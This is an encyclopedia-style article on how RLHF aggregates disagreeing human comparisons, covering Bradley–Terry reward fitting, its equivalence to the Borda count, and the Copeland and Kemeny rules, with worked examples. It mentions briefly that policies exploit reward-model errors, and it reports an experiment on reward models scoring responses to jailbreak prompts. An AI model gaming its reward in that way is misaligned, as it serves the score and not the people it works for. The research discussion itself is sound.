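# Majority-based and Kemeny-style aggregation of human feedback in AI alignment

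## From human comparisons to a reward, and what a majority means

Majority-based aggregation of human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on the judgements of people who disagree. Developers commonly train a model by showing people two responses to the same prompt, asking which is better, fitting a numerical score to the answers, and then training the model to produce responses that score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. It gives each response a single score however many people took part, so when those people want different things, whose view prevails depends on how the score is fitted. A response can receive the highest score even when most people prefer a particular alternative to it.

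Researchers who draw on voting theory have proposed rules that follow majorities instead. Some, such as the Copeland and Kemeny rules, still rank responses, and a numerical score can represent that ranking. Maximal lotteries and Nash learning use probabilities over responses rather than a score.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a language model already trained on worked examples to answer questions rather than continue a text.

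An annotator, a person whose comparisons are used in training, reads a prompt x and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Some projects ask for a ranking of several responses and then break it into pairs, so a ranking of four gives six comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers ask for comparisons because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. However, a comparison records only which response won, not how much better it was.

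The second step fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt one number. In practice this is usually another language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model: an annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a≻b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

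The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ for the one that lost. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

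L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), summed over all comparisons.

Each comparison adds a penalty of about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. The penalty falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. If 80 of 100 annotators choose response a from a single pair, widening a's lead lowers the penalty on 80 comparisons and raises it on 20. The total is smallest where σ of the gap equals 0.8, at a gap of about 1.39. The total doesn't depend on who made each choice, so a hundred answers have the same effect whether they come from a hundred people or from one.

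In the third step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage and treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to each prompt. Training searches for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

the average reward of the policy's responses minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_base. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures that drift: it is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure to score well ends up exploiting its errors. A larger β means a weaker penalty. At the exact optimum the policy has a simple form,

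π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

and the exponential has consequences for everything that follows. Consider two responses that the starting model produces equally often and whose rewards differ by only 0.1. With β = 10, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other; with β = 50, about 148 times as often. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a mistake in aggregation that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the finished product.

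Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward, which gives (1/β) · log(π*/π_base) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, and puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy's probabilities still encode a scalar reward, so DPO is not one of the methods that abandon it.

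Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of feedback. Language models make many of the preference judgements, and Lambert estimates that these cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but low in bias, and AI labels the reverse. Written principles guide some of this AI feedback. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, uses a published "constitution" to produce training data that include rankings of possible responses. Developers still use human judgements as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who do "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. Written principles don't eliminate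 disagreement either, since somebody has to choose them and decide what happens when two of them conflict.

### Noise and disagreement in values

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer response a to response b. One explanation is that a really is better and the other 40 made a mistake. For example, both responses might solve an equation, and the 40 might have missed a sign error in b. Under this explanation, each annotator's judgment is a noisy measurement of which response is better, so recruiting more annotators makes the estimate more accurate. The 40 would probably change their answer if somebody showed them the error.

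Now suppose the prompt comes from someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Response a is warm and reassuring, and response b is a brisk list of things to do tonight. The 40 annotators who chose b want something different from an assistant, and they have made no error. A thousand more annotators would measure the split more precisely, but the disagreement would remain.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes the first explanation. All annotators share one underlying reward, and σ describes the noise in their perception of it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, place maximum-likelihood fitting in a long tradition of work that assumes a common ground truth, and argue that the assumption fails where people have legitimate differences of opinion. The loss, however, depends only on the choices, so a 60–40 split leads to the same reward whether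 it comes from carelessness or conviction.

The meaning of that reward depends on whether the annotators share a standard. If they do, the fitted number estimates how well a response meets it. Otherwise, there is no shared quantity to estimate, and the number is a compromise between the 60 and the 40. Across many responses, the fit combines conflicting individual preferences into one collective ordering, as a voting rule does, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Under ideal conditions, it coincides with the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues therefore place the problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into a collective decision.

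Real data contain both kinds of disagreement. The standard method has worked well on tasks where evaluators mostly agree, and where the question of how to combine votes therefore hardly arises. Noise can also be systematic, in which case adding annotators does not remove it. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford online textbook, cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifted over the day as they tired, and warns that preference labels may shift in the same way. Counting majorities is no better than the standard method at telling mistakes from convictions, because either can produce a 60 to 40 split. The change is in how the outcome is judged, since accuracy is the natural test only when there is a ground truth. Without one, Ge and colleagues propose judging an aggregation method by axioms, which are explicit conditions that a fair or sensible collective ranking ought to meet.

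The analogy with an election has limits. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, but a prompt has practically endless possible responses, and annotators see only a few of them. The reward model has to generalize from their judgments to responses, prompts and people not in the data. The people with a stake in a system are also typically not the ones who label its data, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. A majority of annotators may therefore differ from a majority of users.

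### Majorities, cycles and two axioms

Fix one prompt, and let P(a≻b) be the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b. The majority margin is

M(a,b) = P(a≻b) − P(b≻a),

which is positive when a majority prefers a. If nobody is indifferent, a 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.2 and a unanimous verdict gives a margin of 1.

A Condorcet winner is a response a that a majority prefers to each other response b in a head-to-head comparison, so M(a,b) > 0 for every b other than a. The majority may be made up of different people in each comparison, and a need not be the first choice of most annotators.

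Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose one annotator ranks a≻b≻c, a second b≻c≻a, and a third c≻a≻b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each annotator is consistent. Any ranking of the three responses contradicts at least one majority. A scalar reward cannot represent the cycle because numbers are ordered: if r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), then r(a) > r(c), even though the majority prefers c to a.

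Two axioms recur throughout the literature on majority methods. One is Pareto optimality (PO), which requires a rule to rank a above b if every annotator prefers a to b. Annotators rarely all agree, but a method that violates PO disregards the strongest signal that comparisons can give. In ordinary voting theory, where a rule may output any ranking, every standard voting method satisfies PO.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is a stronger requirement. Ge and colleagues call a ranking a PMC ranking if, for every pair a and b, it places a above b exactly when more than half of the annotators prefer a to b. At most one such ranking can exist, and none exists if the majority preferences contain a cycle or any pair is exactly tied. PMC requires the rule to output the PMC ranking whenever one exists and is attainable.

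The word "attainable" is needed because a reward model cannot produce every ranking. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. If the only feature is length, and three responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3, a linear reward can rank them from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but no weight puts the middle one on top. If the majorities favour the middle one, PMC does not constrain this reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment (2026)* paraphrases PMC more simply, saying that the rewards agree with the majority on a pair of responses. If this must hold for every pair, no reward model can satisfy it when the majorities form a cycle, so the conditional version is preferable.

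PMC and PO overlap, but neither can replace the other. When an attainable PMC ranking exists, following it also respects every unanimous preference, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. When majorities form a cycle, PMC imposes no requirement, but PO still applies to any pair on which everyone agrees. Voting theorists regard PO as a minimum requirement. PMC is more contentious, and some well-established voting methods, including the Borda count, fail it.

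### Five annotators and three responses

A small example will serve for comparing the rules. Five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

- three annotators rank A≻B≻C;
- two annotators rank B≻C≻A.

For example, A could be a blunt answer, B a gentle one, and C a gentle one with a lot of padding. Three of the five annotators value bluntness most, so they rank A first. The other two dislike bluntness so much that they prefer even C to A. All five prefer B to C.

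| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | P(first≻second) | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A beats B and C by three votes to two each, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by five votes to zero. The ranking A≻B≻C therefore agrees with the majority on every pair. PO requires only that B rank above C, while PMC requires the full ranking A≻B≻C, provided the reward model can express it.

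If each response can receive its own scalar reward, any rewards with r(A) > r(B) > r(C) reproduce the majority's ranking, though a given training method may not arrive at them. There is a case for B, because two of the five annotators put A last and nobody puts B last. A rule that satisfies PMC must still rank A first.

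## What Bradley–Terry reward learning does with disagreement

When annotators disagree, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses annotators compared them with. A majority in one comparison counts only as part of that average. With the five annotators and three responses above, the reward ranks B first, although three of the five annotators prefer A to both B and C.

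### The Borda theorem

Fix one prompt, and let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that annotators compare, two independent draws per comparison. The Borda score of a response y is

Borda(y) = E[P(y≻z)], with z drawn from D,

the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. If the draw happens to be y itself, it counts as half a win.

The theorem makes two idealised assumptions: the data determine P(y≻z) exactly for every pair, and each response can take any reward, regardless of the others' rewards. Under these assumptions, if a finite reward function r minimises the expected Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

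The proof starts from a single pair. Write t = r(y) − r(z). The expected loss on the pair is −P(y≻z) log σ(t) − P(z≻y) log σ(−t), and its derivative with respect to t is σ(t) − P(y≻z), the predicted chance that y wins minus the observed one. Since r(y) enters every comparison that involves y, a small change in r(y) alters the total loss in proportion to the average of these differences over z. At the minimum that average is zero, so

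E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y) for every response y.

The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate, while it may get individual pairs wrong.

Define f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))]. This function is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The equation above becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y), so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

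The loss has no finite minimum if one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's reward always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore add a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². When pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side of the equation. This term also increases with r(y), so the rewards still rank responses by Borda score.

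If annotators shared one reward and chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a response with a higher reward would win more than half its comparisons with any response with a lower one. Borda scores and majorities can therefore rank responses differently only when no single reward explains the choices.

Real datasets are far from complete. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. The paper contrasts this with chatbot arenas, where people vote on the answers of competing language models. In one such dataset, 130 models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. Reward models compensate for the shortage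 by predicting rewards from features of the text. The theorem describes what such a model would approach with unlimited data and flexibility. A restricted reward function can fail in additional ways.

The result carries over to the policy. Halpern and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that rises with that response's Borda score.

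### From tournaments to hidden context

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech restated it later. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the win probabilities. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) has the version closest to the theorem above, which Siththaranjan and colleagues restated for RLHF.

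They also gave a general reason to expect the Bradley–Terry assumption to fail. They use the term hidden context for any information that affects people's comparisons but doesn't reach the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool the answers anonymously, as well as the criterion the annotator was applying, the day of the week if it influences judgement, and random lapses of attention. The utility u(a, h) of a response a depends on a hidden variable h, while the reward model receives only a. The comparisons show how often u(a, h) exceeds u(b, h) as h varies. The reward model has to combine these cases into a single reward for a, and by the theorem it does so by Borda score.

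Their illustration is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask users which responses they find helpful. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal. A majority rule would make the same choice, however, because neither method measures how strongly the minority cares.

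The same paper includes an experiment on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without indicating which criterion applied to each comparison. They then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

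The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The harmlessness model was useless for judging ordinary answers, since it picked the more helpful one only 49.5% of the time, against 68.2% for the combined model. Merging the criteria therefore made the model worse at rejecting harmful responses than training on harmlessness alone, but the experiment doesn't show that Borda in particular was responsible, since any single ranking would have had to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

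They propose predicting a distribution of possible utilities for each response, which is wide where the hidden context matters. Scoring responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The method still uses a scalar reward, since each response is scored by a single number.

### The five annotators again

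Recall that three annotators rank A≻B≻C and two rank B≻C≻A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, ranking by Borda score is the same as ranking by expected wins against the other two responses:

- A wins 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, for a total of 1.2;
- B wins 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, for a total of 1.4;
- C wins 0.4 against A and nothing against B, for a total of 0.4.

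With A's reward set to 0, the equations for the win rates give B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. B ranks first.

| Pair | Observed share for the first | Fitted probability for the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A against C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit gets every total right, including B's, whose fitted probabilities of 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C add up to 1.4. But it reverses the contest between A and B, because no three rewards can match all three observations. To match A's 60% share against each of B and C, A's reward would have to be 0.41 higher than each of theirs, which would make B's and C's rewards equal. To match the unanimous preference for B over C, the gap between their rewards would have to be as wide as possible. The loss is smallest when B's reward is above A's and C's is well below both.

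If annotators had seen only A and B, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Adding C gives B the higher reward, even though no annotator changes their mind about A and B and nobody prefers C to B. If β = 10 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, the policy trained without C gives A about 58 times as often as B, while the policy trained with C gives B more than 20 times as often as A.

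### Which responses annotators compare

Equal numbers of comparisons for each pair were a convenient assumption. Suppose instead that C makes up a share c of the responses drawn for comparison. Then

Borda(B) − Borda(A) = 0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1,

so B ranks first when C supplies more than a fifth of the draws, and A ranks first when it supplies less. How the remaining draws divide between A and B makes no difference. In practice c depends on which language model wrote the candidate responses and on how developers filtered them. Two teams could question the same five people about the same three responses and end up with opposite rewards.

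Paraphrases change these shares without anyone intending it. A language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give a few substantive answers in many wordings. Suppose it produces three rewordings of B, and annotators judge each one exactly as they judge B. If all six responses are sampled equally, C's share falls from a third to a sixth, and A overtakes B, which ranked first before the rewordings were added.

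Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate can't alter the outcome in this way. The Borda count is well known to violate this requirement. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt the requirement to rewards. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and changes every other reward arbitrarily little.

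They show that standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test with a population of three types, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of annotators. About 64% of choices favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a. If each response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the win totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises b's total by 0.64 and a's by only 0.45, so b moves ahead, by 2.14 to 2.04. The majorities form a cycle, so they don't settle which response should win, but the winner shouldn't change when the copy adds no new information about anyone's preferences.

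Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting the comparisons. Each response y has a weight w(y), the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. A comparison between y and z counts in proportion to w(y) · w(z), so responses in a crowded region count for less. For example, in a unit square with candidates at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth candidate at (0.9,1) takes most of the weight of (1,1). Those two candidates then have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of (0,0) and (1,0) fall to 0.34 and 0.24. As the fourth candidate approaches (1,1), the pair's combined weight approaches 0.375 and the other two weights approach their original values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's rewards change gradually from one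 response to a similar one.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard reward rated descriptions of romance highest on the original data, but rated art highest after near-duplicates were added. The weighted rewards hardly changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur and that the repair can work, but it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberately unbalanced dataset. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is, and they suspect that ordinary answers to such a prompt would be less sharply divided by topic.

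The repair also depends on someone choosing a numerical representation of the text and the space of possible responses. A poor choice could make two answers count as duplicates when people see an important difference between them. The weighting also doesn't make the reward agree with majorities, because it still ranks responses by average wins, with the weights replacing sampling frequencies. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, B ranks first however many paraphrases of it the data contain.

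### The argument against Borda

These findings support an argument against Bradley–Terry training wherever annotators differ in values:

1. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score.
2. A Borda ranking can place one response above another because of the other responses in the data, even when a majority prefers the lower-ranked response to every alternative.
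3. The mix of responses in the data depends largely on how developers generated them, and tells us little about what people want.
4. A collective ranking should not depend on such accidents, and it should follow majorities when they are consistent.

The theorem establishes the first premise for the ideal case. Actual training only approximates this case, but there is no reason to expect its errors to restore the majority's order. The example with five annotators proves the second premise.

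The claim about the mix of responses is empirical. Halpern and colleagues make a good case that near-duplicates arise naturally, because language models concentrate their output on a few kinds of answer. But the Paris experiment can't show how often near-duplicates change which response ranks first.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, which demands both stability and following majorities. Somebody who only wants stability could keep Borda and weight the comparisons, as Procaccia and colleagues propose, so the demand to follow majorities needs a separate defence. One argument for it is that the Borda order can disagree with majorities and average utility at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward can get the order wrong even when, in every pair, most feedback favours the response with the higher average utility. The five annotators would be such a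 case if the three who like A liked it far more than they liked anything else.

Borda also rewards strategic answers. If two of the three annotators who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's expected wins fall from 1.4 to 1.0, and A, still on 1.2, wins. Under a majority rule, these annotators would have got A by answering honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem weakens this objection, since it shows that essentially every voting rule for three or more candidates rewards misreporting in some situation. Annotators would also need to know a good deal about the other answers in the dataset to misreport successfully.

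### The defence of Borda

Borda's supporters would say that B deserves to win because nobody ranks it last. The rule generally favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority likes and everyone else dislikes. This is attractive for an assistant that gives much the same answer to millions of users. The usual complaint, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that the rule favours bland answers, since an inoffensive answer can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

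The economist Eric Maskin offers a more systematic defence, starting from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of the early 1950s. The theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter total control, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. This last condition requires the collective order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders x and y. Borda violates it, as the effect of adding C shows.

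In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the condition is too strict. Its best justification is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who take first-place votes from a similar rival and so cause someone else to win. But it also forbids any use of evidence about how strongly people feel. In his example, 45% of voters rank x≻z≻y and 55% rank y≻x≻z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. If the first group instead ranks x≻y≻z, y wins by 255 to 245. No voter has changed their order of x and y, but the first group originally placed z between them, which suggests that they saw a larger difference between x and y.

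Maskin proves that this inference is sound on average under an assumption called exchangeability, which means that before learning anything specific about the candidates, an observer has no reason to treat their utilities differently. Suppose the three utilities are high, middle and low. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is the full distance from high to low. If z lies above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. Under exchangeability each arrangement of the three values is equally likely, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between.

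The same reasoning applies to the five annotators, three of whom rank A directly above B and two of whom rank B above A with C in between. Borda in effect counts one step for each of the three who prefer A and two steps for each of the two who prefer B, so B wins by four to three, whereas a majority rule counts each annotator once and A wins by three to two.

Maskin therefore proposes a modified independence condition, under which the collective order of x and y may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates the voter places between them. Plurality and runoff voting still fail this condition because they allow spoilers. Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition and several milder ones. The milder conditions require a rule to accept every combination of rankings, treat voters alike, treat candidates alike, respond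 positively when a candidate gains support, and avoid sudden jumps. They also require that if separate groups of voters would each produce the same strict ranking, its top candidate also comes first when the groups vote together. According to Maskin, almost all standard voting rules meet these milder conditions, so the modified independence condition distinguishes Borda from them.

Every one of those conditions is necessary for the result. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that are far from Borda, yet satisfy modified independence, respect unanimity, treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and respond positively to support. Accepting Maskin's point about strength of preference therefore does not by itself commit someone to Borda. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence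 condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters by adding an axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome.

The wider dispute between the Borda count and majority rule goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet argued for majority rule. Donald Saari has since written one of the most thorough defences of the Borda count. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* rejects that defence and Saari's objections to majority rule.

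For language models, the weak point in Maskin's argument is exchangeability. This assumption is reasonable in an election whose candidates are not yet known, but much less so when a model generates the candidates and several are versions of the same answer. In the five-annotator example, C is B with padding. The two annotators who dislike bluntness would place any gentle answer above A, so C's position between B and A is little evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A. A second padded version would widen the gap in rank, and Borda would count the extra step as further evidence of a strong preference.

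## The Copeland and Kemeny rules

An aggregation rule must return a result even when majority preferences form a cycle, and the Copeland and Kemeny rules handle cycles differently. Copeland uses only which response wins each comparison, while Kemeny also uses the margins. If there are no cycles and no exact ties, both rules return the majority ranking.

### Counting wins

The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses that it beats by majority:

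Copeland(a) = the number of responses b with M(a,b) > 0.

The Copeland rule ranks responses from highest score to lowest and breaks ties arbitrarily. In the five-annotator example, A beats both other responses and scores 2, B beats only C and scores 1, and C scores 0. The rule therefore ranks A≻B≻C, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward put B first.

The Copeland rule satisfies Pareto optimality. Suppose every annotator prefers response a to response b. Any annotator who prefers b to a third response c then also prefers a to c, so a beats every response that b beats. It also beats b, so its score is at least one higher than b's.

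The Copeland rule counts a 51% win the same as a unanimous one, and ignoring margins in this way leads to ties. Scores for m responses run from 0 to m − 1, so they can all differ only if one response beats all the others, the next beats all but that one, and so on. In that case the ranking agrees with every majority, so whenever there is a majority cycle, at least two responses have the same Copeland score.

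### Counting disagreements

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the other rule in 1959. It measures the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs that they order differently, so A≻B≻C is at distance 1 from B≻A≻C and at distance 3 from C≻B≻A. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, define Kemeny's rule as choosing the ranking with the smallest average distance to the rankings that people submitted. The same ranking minimises the total number of disagreements,

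D(R) = Σ n(b≻a), summed over all pairs in which R places a above b,

where n(b≻a) is the number of annotators who prefer b to a. With the five annotators, A≻B≻C has 4 disagreements, because two people object to placing A above B and the same two object to placing A above C. B≻A≻C has 5, B≻C≻A has 6, and the other three rankings have 9 or more. Kemeny therefore also returns A≻B≻C.

Majority margins give an equivalent definition. With n annotators and no indifference, n(b≻a) = (n/2)(1 − M(a,b)), so the ranking with the fewest disagreements is also the one that maximises

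S(R) = Σ M(a,b), summed over all pairs in which R places a above b.

This version needs only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, so nobody has to rank the whole list. A ranking gains the margin of every majority it follows and loses the margin of every majority it overrules. When majorities form a cycle, Kemeny therefore overrules those with the smallest combined margin. If some ranking overrules none, Kemeny returns it, and so satisfies PMC. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) point out in *Beyond Kemeny Medians* that this ranking is then unique and matches Copeland's, provided no pair is tied.

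A scalar reward can represent the output of either rule, since any rewards that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom preserve its order. The ranking doesn't determine the gaps between rewards, but the trained policy's probabilities depend exponentially on those gaps. Methods that train reward models on these rules therefore have to set the gaps as well as replace the counts with smooth functions.

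### A cycle among eleven annotators

Now suppose that eleven annotators rank the three responses as follows:

- five rank A≻B≻C;
- four rank B≻C≻A;
- two rank C≻A≻B.

A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Each response wins one comparison, so all three tie under the Copeland rule.

Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. If a ranking could follow all three, it would still have 11 disagreements, from the 4, 2 and 5 annotators who voted against them. Each majority that a ranking contradicts adds its margin in votes to this total.

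| Ranking | Majorities overruled | Margin overruled, in votes | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | C over A | 1 | 12 |
| B≻C≻A | A over B | 3 | 14 |
| B≻A≻C | A over B, C over A | 4 | 15 |
| C≻A≻B | B over C | 7 | 18 |
| A≻C≻B | C over A, B over C | 8 | 19 |
| C≻B≻A | A over B, B over C | 10 | 21 |

Kemeny drops the weakest majority, C over A, and returns A≻B≻C. A would be the Condorcet winner if one of the two annotators who rank C≻A≻B swapped C and A. Borda ranks B first because B wins 13 of its 22 individual comparisons, compared with 12 for A and 8 for C. For the same cycle, maximal lotteries return probabilities for the three responses instead of a ranking.

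The economist Duncan Black proposed a compromise that chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one and uses Borda otherwise. Here it would choose B. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, describe this proposal as somewhat ad hoc, since it joins two rules rather than starting from the properties a voting rule ought to have.

The Kemeny rule doesn't always resolve a cycle. If three annotators each hold a different one of the three rankings above, every majority is 2 to 1, and dropping any one of them adds the same amount of disagreement with the annotators.

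With more responses, Kemeny can also overrule very large majorities. In *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*, Phung and Hamel (2024) prove that, among m responses, every Kemeny ranking respects a preference that more than a fraction 1 − 1/m of annotators share. This guarantee is close to the best possible. Among ten responses, every Kemeny ranking respects a preference held by more than 90% of annotators, but 80% can prefer x to y while every Kemeny ranking places y above x. This can happen when majorities place many other responses below y and above x, because moving x above y would then overrule a majority for each of those responses.

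### Merging groups of annotators

If a rule gives the same result for comparisons from two separate pools of annotators, it should also give that result when the pools are merged. Voting theorists call this requirement consistency, reinforcement or separability. Borda satisfies it because the scores from the two pools add up.

A rule that only picks a winner cannot both be consistent and always choose the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick's proof of this can be adapted to the cycle above. Doubling the eleven annotators to 22 in the same proportions leaves A first under Kemeny. In a second pool, eight annotators rank A≻C≻B and seven rank C≻A≻B, so A is the Condorcet winner. In the merged pool of 37, C beats both A and B by 19 to 18. Kemeny therefore violates consistency, because it chooses A from each pool but C, the Condorcet winner, from the merged pool.

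This result does not apply to Kemeny as a rule for rankings. The two pools agree that A comes first, but their full Kemeny rankings are A≻B≻C and A≻C≻B. Consistency for rankings applies only when both pools share a full Kemeny ranking, so it does not apply here. Kemeny satisfies it because disagreements add across pools, so a ranking with the fewest in each pool also has the fewest in total.

Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's is the only ranking rule with three properties:

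- Neutrality: the rule treats all the alternatives alike.
- Consistency: if two groups share at least one acceptable ranking, the acceptable rankings for the merged group are exactly those they share.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers a to b, no acceptable ranking places b immediately above a. If a and b are tied and adjacent, swapping them gives another acceptable ranking.

The Kemeny rule has the Condorcet property because swapping two neighbours in a ranking doesn't change the order of any other pair, so putting them in the majority's order always reduces the number of disagreements.

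Copeland lacks both consistency and this form of the Condorcet property. For the eleven annotators, it ties all three responses, so every ranking is acceptable, including B≻A≻C. That ranking places B immediately above A, although A beats B by 7 to 4. In a second group, two annotators rank B≻A≻C and one ranks A≻B≻C, so Copeland returns B≻A≻C. Consistency would then require B≻A≻C for all fourteen annotators. But A beats both B and C by 8 to 6 in the merged group, so Copeland returns A≻B≻C.

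The theorem is a strong argument for Kemeny if the output has to be a ranking. It is weaker for a developer who cares mainly about the top response, since Kemeny's winner can still change, as it did in the merged pool of 37. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) cites a related difficulty that Hervé Moulin identified in 1988. Under every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, a voter can sometimes get a better result by abstaining.

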